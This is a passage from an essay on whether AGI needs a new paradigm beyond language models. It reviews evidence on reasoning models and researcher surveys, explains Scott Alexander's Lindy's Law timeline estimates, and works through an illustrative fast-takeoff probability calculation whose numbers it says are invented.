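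Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017, and that its advantage kept growing as companies trained larger networks. If a similar invention arrived, even impressive first results could understate what it would do at a larger scale.

### Whether reinforcement learning was a new paradigm

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can reasonably be called either a new paradigm or an extension of the existing one. It changed the relation between computing power, data and ability, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of from existing text, and a developer can get better answers by letting it reason for longer. But the model is still the same type of network, it starts from the pretrained weights, and training still adjusts them in small steps.

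Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) measured how AI progress changed when reasoning models appeared in 2024. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

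The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and recent training hasn't focused on working under those limits. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change. Epoch AI also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer reasoning, because developers introduced both within a few months.

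In 2023, the claim that predicting text would never be enough and that AI needed a new paradigm would have been a poor reason to expect a delay. A sceptic who made this claim was right if reinforcement learning was a new paradigm, but it arrived within about a year and progress sped up. If reinforcement learning was instead an extension of existing methods, the sceptic underestimated how much people could add to them.

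New paradigms don't always arrive on time. A list of the steps that led to today's systems can suggest that they do, because it leaves out the methods that failed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that Frank Rosenblatt designed a simple neural network in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules. Modern deep learning didn't take over until around 2010. Researchers now have far more money and computing power than they did then, which is a good reason to expect a shorter wait next time but doesn't guarantee one.

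### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful than company staff.

A majority that large deserves some weight, but the survey came out only months after the first reasoning models. Some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs, and few people now propose relying on those alone. The survey also didn't ask whether current systems would help to find whatever was missing. Transformer's account of researchers who have left the main approach calls their case a hunch, because there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. That seems fair,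 but the belief that scaling will keep working all the way to general cognition is also a hunch.

### If something new is needed

The claim that current systems will be part of the eventual system is much easier to accept, and some prominent critics of language models come close to accepting it. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who propose a system that learns partly by observation and partly by action, with a controller that decides when to do each. Learning by observation, such as text prediction, scales well but can't tell correlation from causation. Learning by action can discover new solutions, but it needs an enormous number of attempts. They think animals combine the two all the time, while AI developers join them by hand.

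This proposal doesn't require keeping today's language models. Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he wants agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. A finished system could therefore use the principle behind language models without including one. If Byrnes is right that imitation would hold back a brain-like AI, the system might not use that principle either.

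Current systems already help researchers look for the missing parts by writing code and running experiments. There is much less evidence that they can supply the ideas. In the NeurIPS experiments, agents did the engineering but stayed with weak approaches. Finding a new paradigm requires recognising when an approach has failed, but a person could make that decision while agents did the rest of the work.

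The claim about money is close to certain. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling", and says it is now time for research again, "just with big computers". He and several others have left large companies to look for alternatives, including world models and systems based purely on reinforcement learning, with billions of dollars from investors. All of them may fail, but more people can afford to look for alternatives than ever before.

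Scott Alexander tries to turn this into a date. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, he treats discoveries as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and language models will share. He expects AGI to use neural networks because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. LeCun thinks the wrong turn came with language models, around 2017. To estimate the wait for an equally large discovery, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. His estimates fit the formula

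chance of waiting more than s further years = t / (t + s)

where t is the number of years since the last such discovery. For the transformer, t was 9 in 2026. The chance of waiting more than 3 years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the discovery comes sooner. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning. The rest of the table applies the same formula.

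| The missing discovery is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The first two rows support Alexander's main point, that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI in the distant future. But they also leave a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 or 48 years, depending on the row. The third row shows how much the estimate depends on his claim that AGI will use neural networks. David Deutsch would probably say that the missing idea is about how minds create explanations, and that we can't infer how old that problem is from the fact that the brain is a neural network.

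The rule also estimates the wait for any discovery of a certain size, which may not be the one AGI needs. Researchers could invent something as important as the transformer and find that it helps with video but not with continual learning. If Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is right that several ideas have to come in sequence, each wait starts only after the last one ends. Alexander considers the rule an upper bound on the wait, because there are far more researchers than before and AI will soon add to their number. That is a reason to shorten the estimates, but "upper bound" seems too strong for estimates based on the age of a single invention.

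He also expects very little delay once somebody has the idea. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time was spent building bigger computers, which AI companies now have. If scaling stopped working, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would then continue from the same level at the same rate. He therefore thinks extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if language models never become AGI.

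Byrnes agrees that AGI needs a new paradigm but expects progress to follow a very different curve. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that most of the work comes before the new kind of AI is "relevant at all", and that capabilities then jump. On this view, progress would not resume where language models stopped, so extrapolating the trend would overestimate progress until someone found the new paradigm and greatly underestimate it afterwards. Large computers would also matter less, because he thinks the new AI would need very little computing.

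Recent history fits neither Alexander's view nor Byrnes's perfectly. Transformers and reasoning models both became useful soon after they appeared, which fits Alexander's view better. But both also improved faster than what they replaced, so "the same rate" may be too low. This is partly a selection effect, because companies adopt a new method only if they expect it to do better. Neither case involved the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind, which would learn about the world from scratch, so he can reasonably say that they are weak evidence about it.

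### An illustrative forecast

A forecast with invented numbers shows how much of the sceptics' conclusion depends on the claim that current methods will fail. Choose some period, such as the next ten years. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the current line of machine learning is enough to reach general cognition in that time, and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if it is. If it isn't enough, suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody finds a new paradigm that is, and a 60% chance of a fast takeoff if they do. Then

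chance of fast takeoff = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.15 + 0.084 ≈ 23%

If the sceptic proved that the current line will fail, the first part would disappear and the second would grow, because it would no longer be multiplied by 0.7. The total chance would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. That is roughly half the original risk, but most people wouldn't ignore a 12% chance of something this important.

The table keeps the 50% and 60% fixed and changes the other two inputs, which are all invented.

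| Case | Current line is enough | Otherwise, someone finds a new paradigm | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 30% | 20% | about 23% |
| Current line certainly fails | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| It fails, but doubles the chance of finding a new paradigm | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| It fails, and the missing ideas are very hard to find | 0% | 2% | about 1% |

In the third case, the sceptic is completely right about what language models can become, but the risk is still slightly higher than at the start because the models are good tools. The risk falls to 1% only in the fourth case, and to support that case the sceptic needs evidence about how hard the missing ideas are to find. Evidence that language models forget what they learn, or need too many examples, doesn't show how hard those ideas are to find.

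The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, but one would affect another. If progress stopped, investors might withdraw, and the search for a new paradigm could lose its funding. Or the companies might move thousands of researchers and most of their computers to that search, as Alexander expects. The 20% could therefore rise or fall after a failure.
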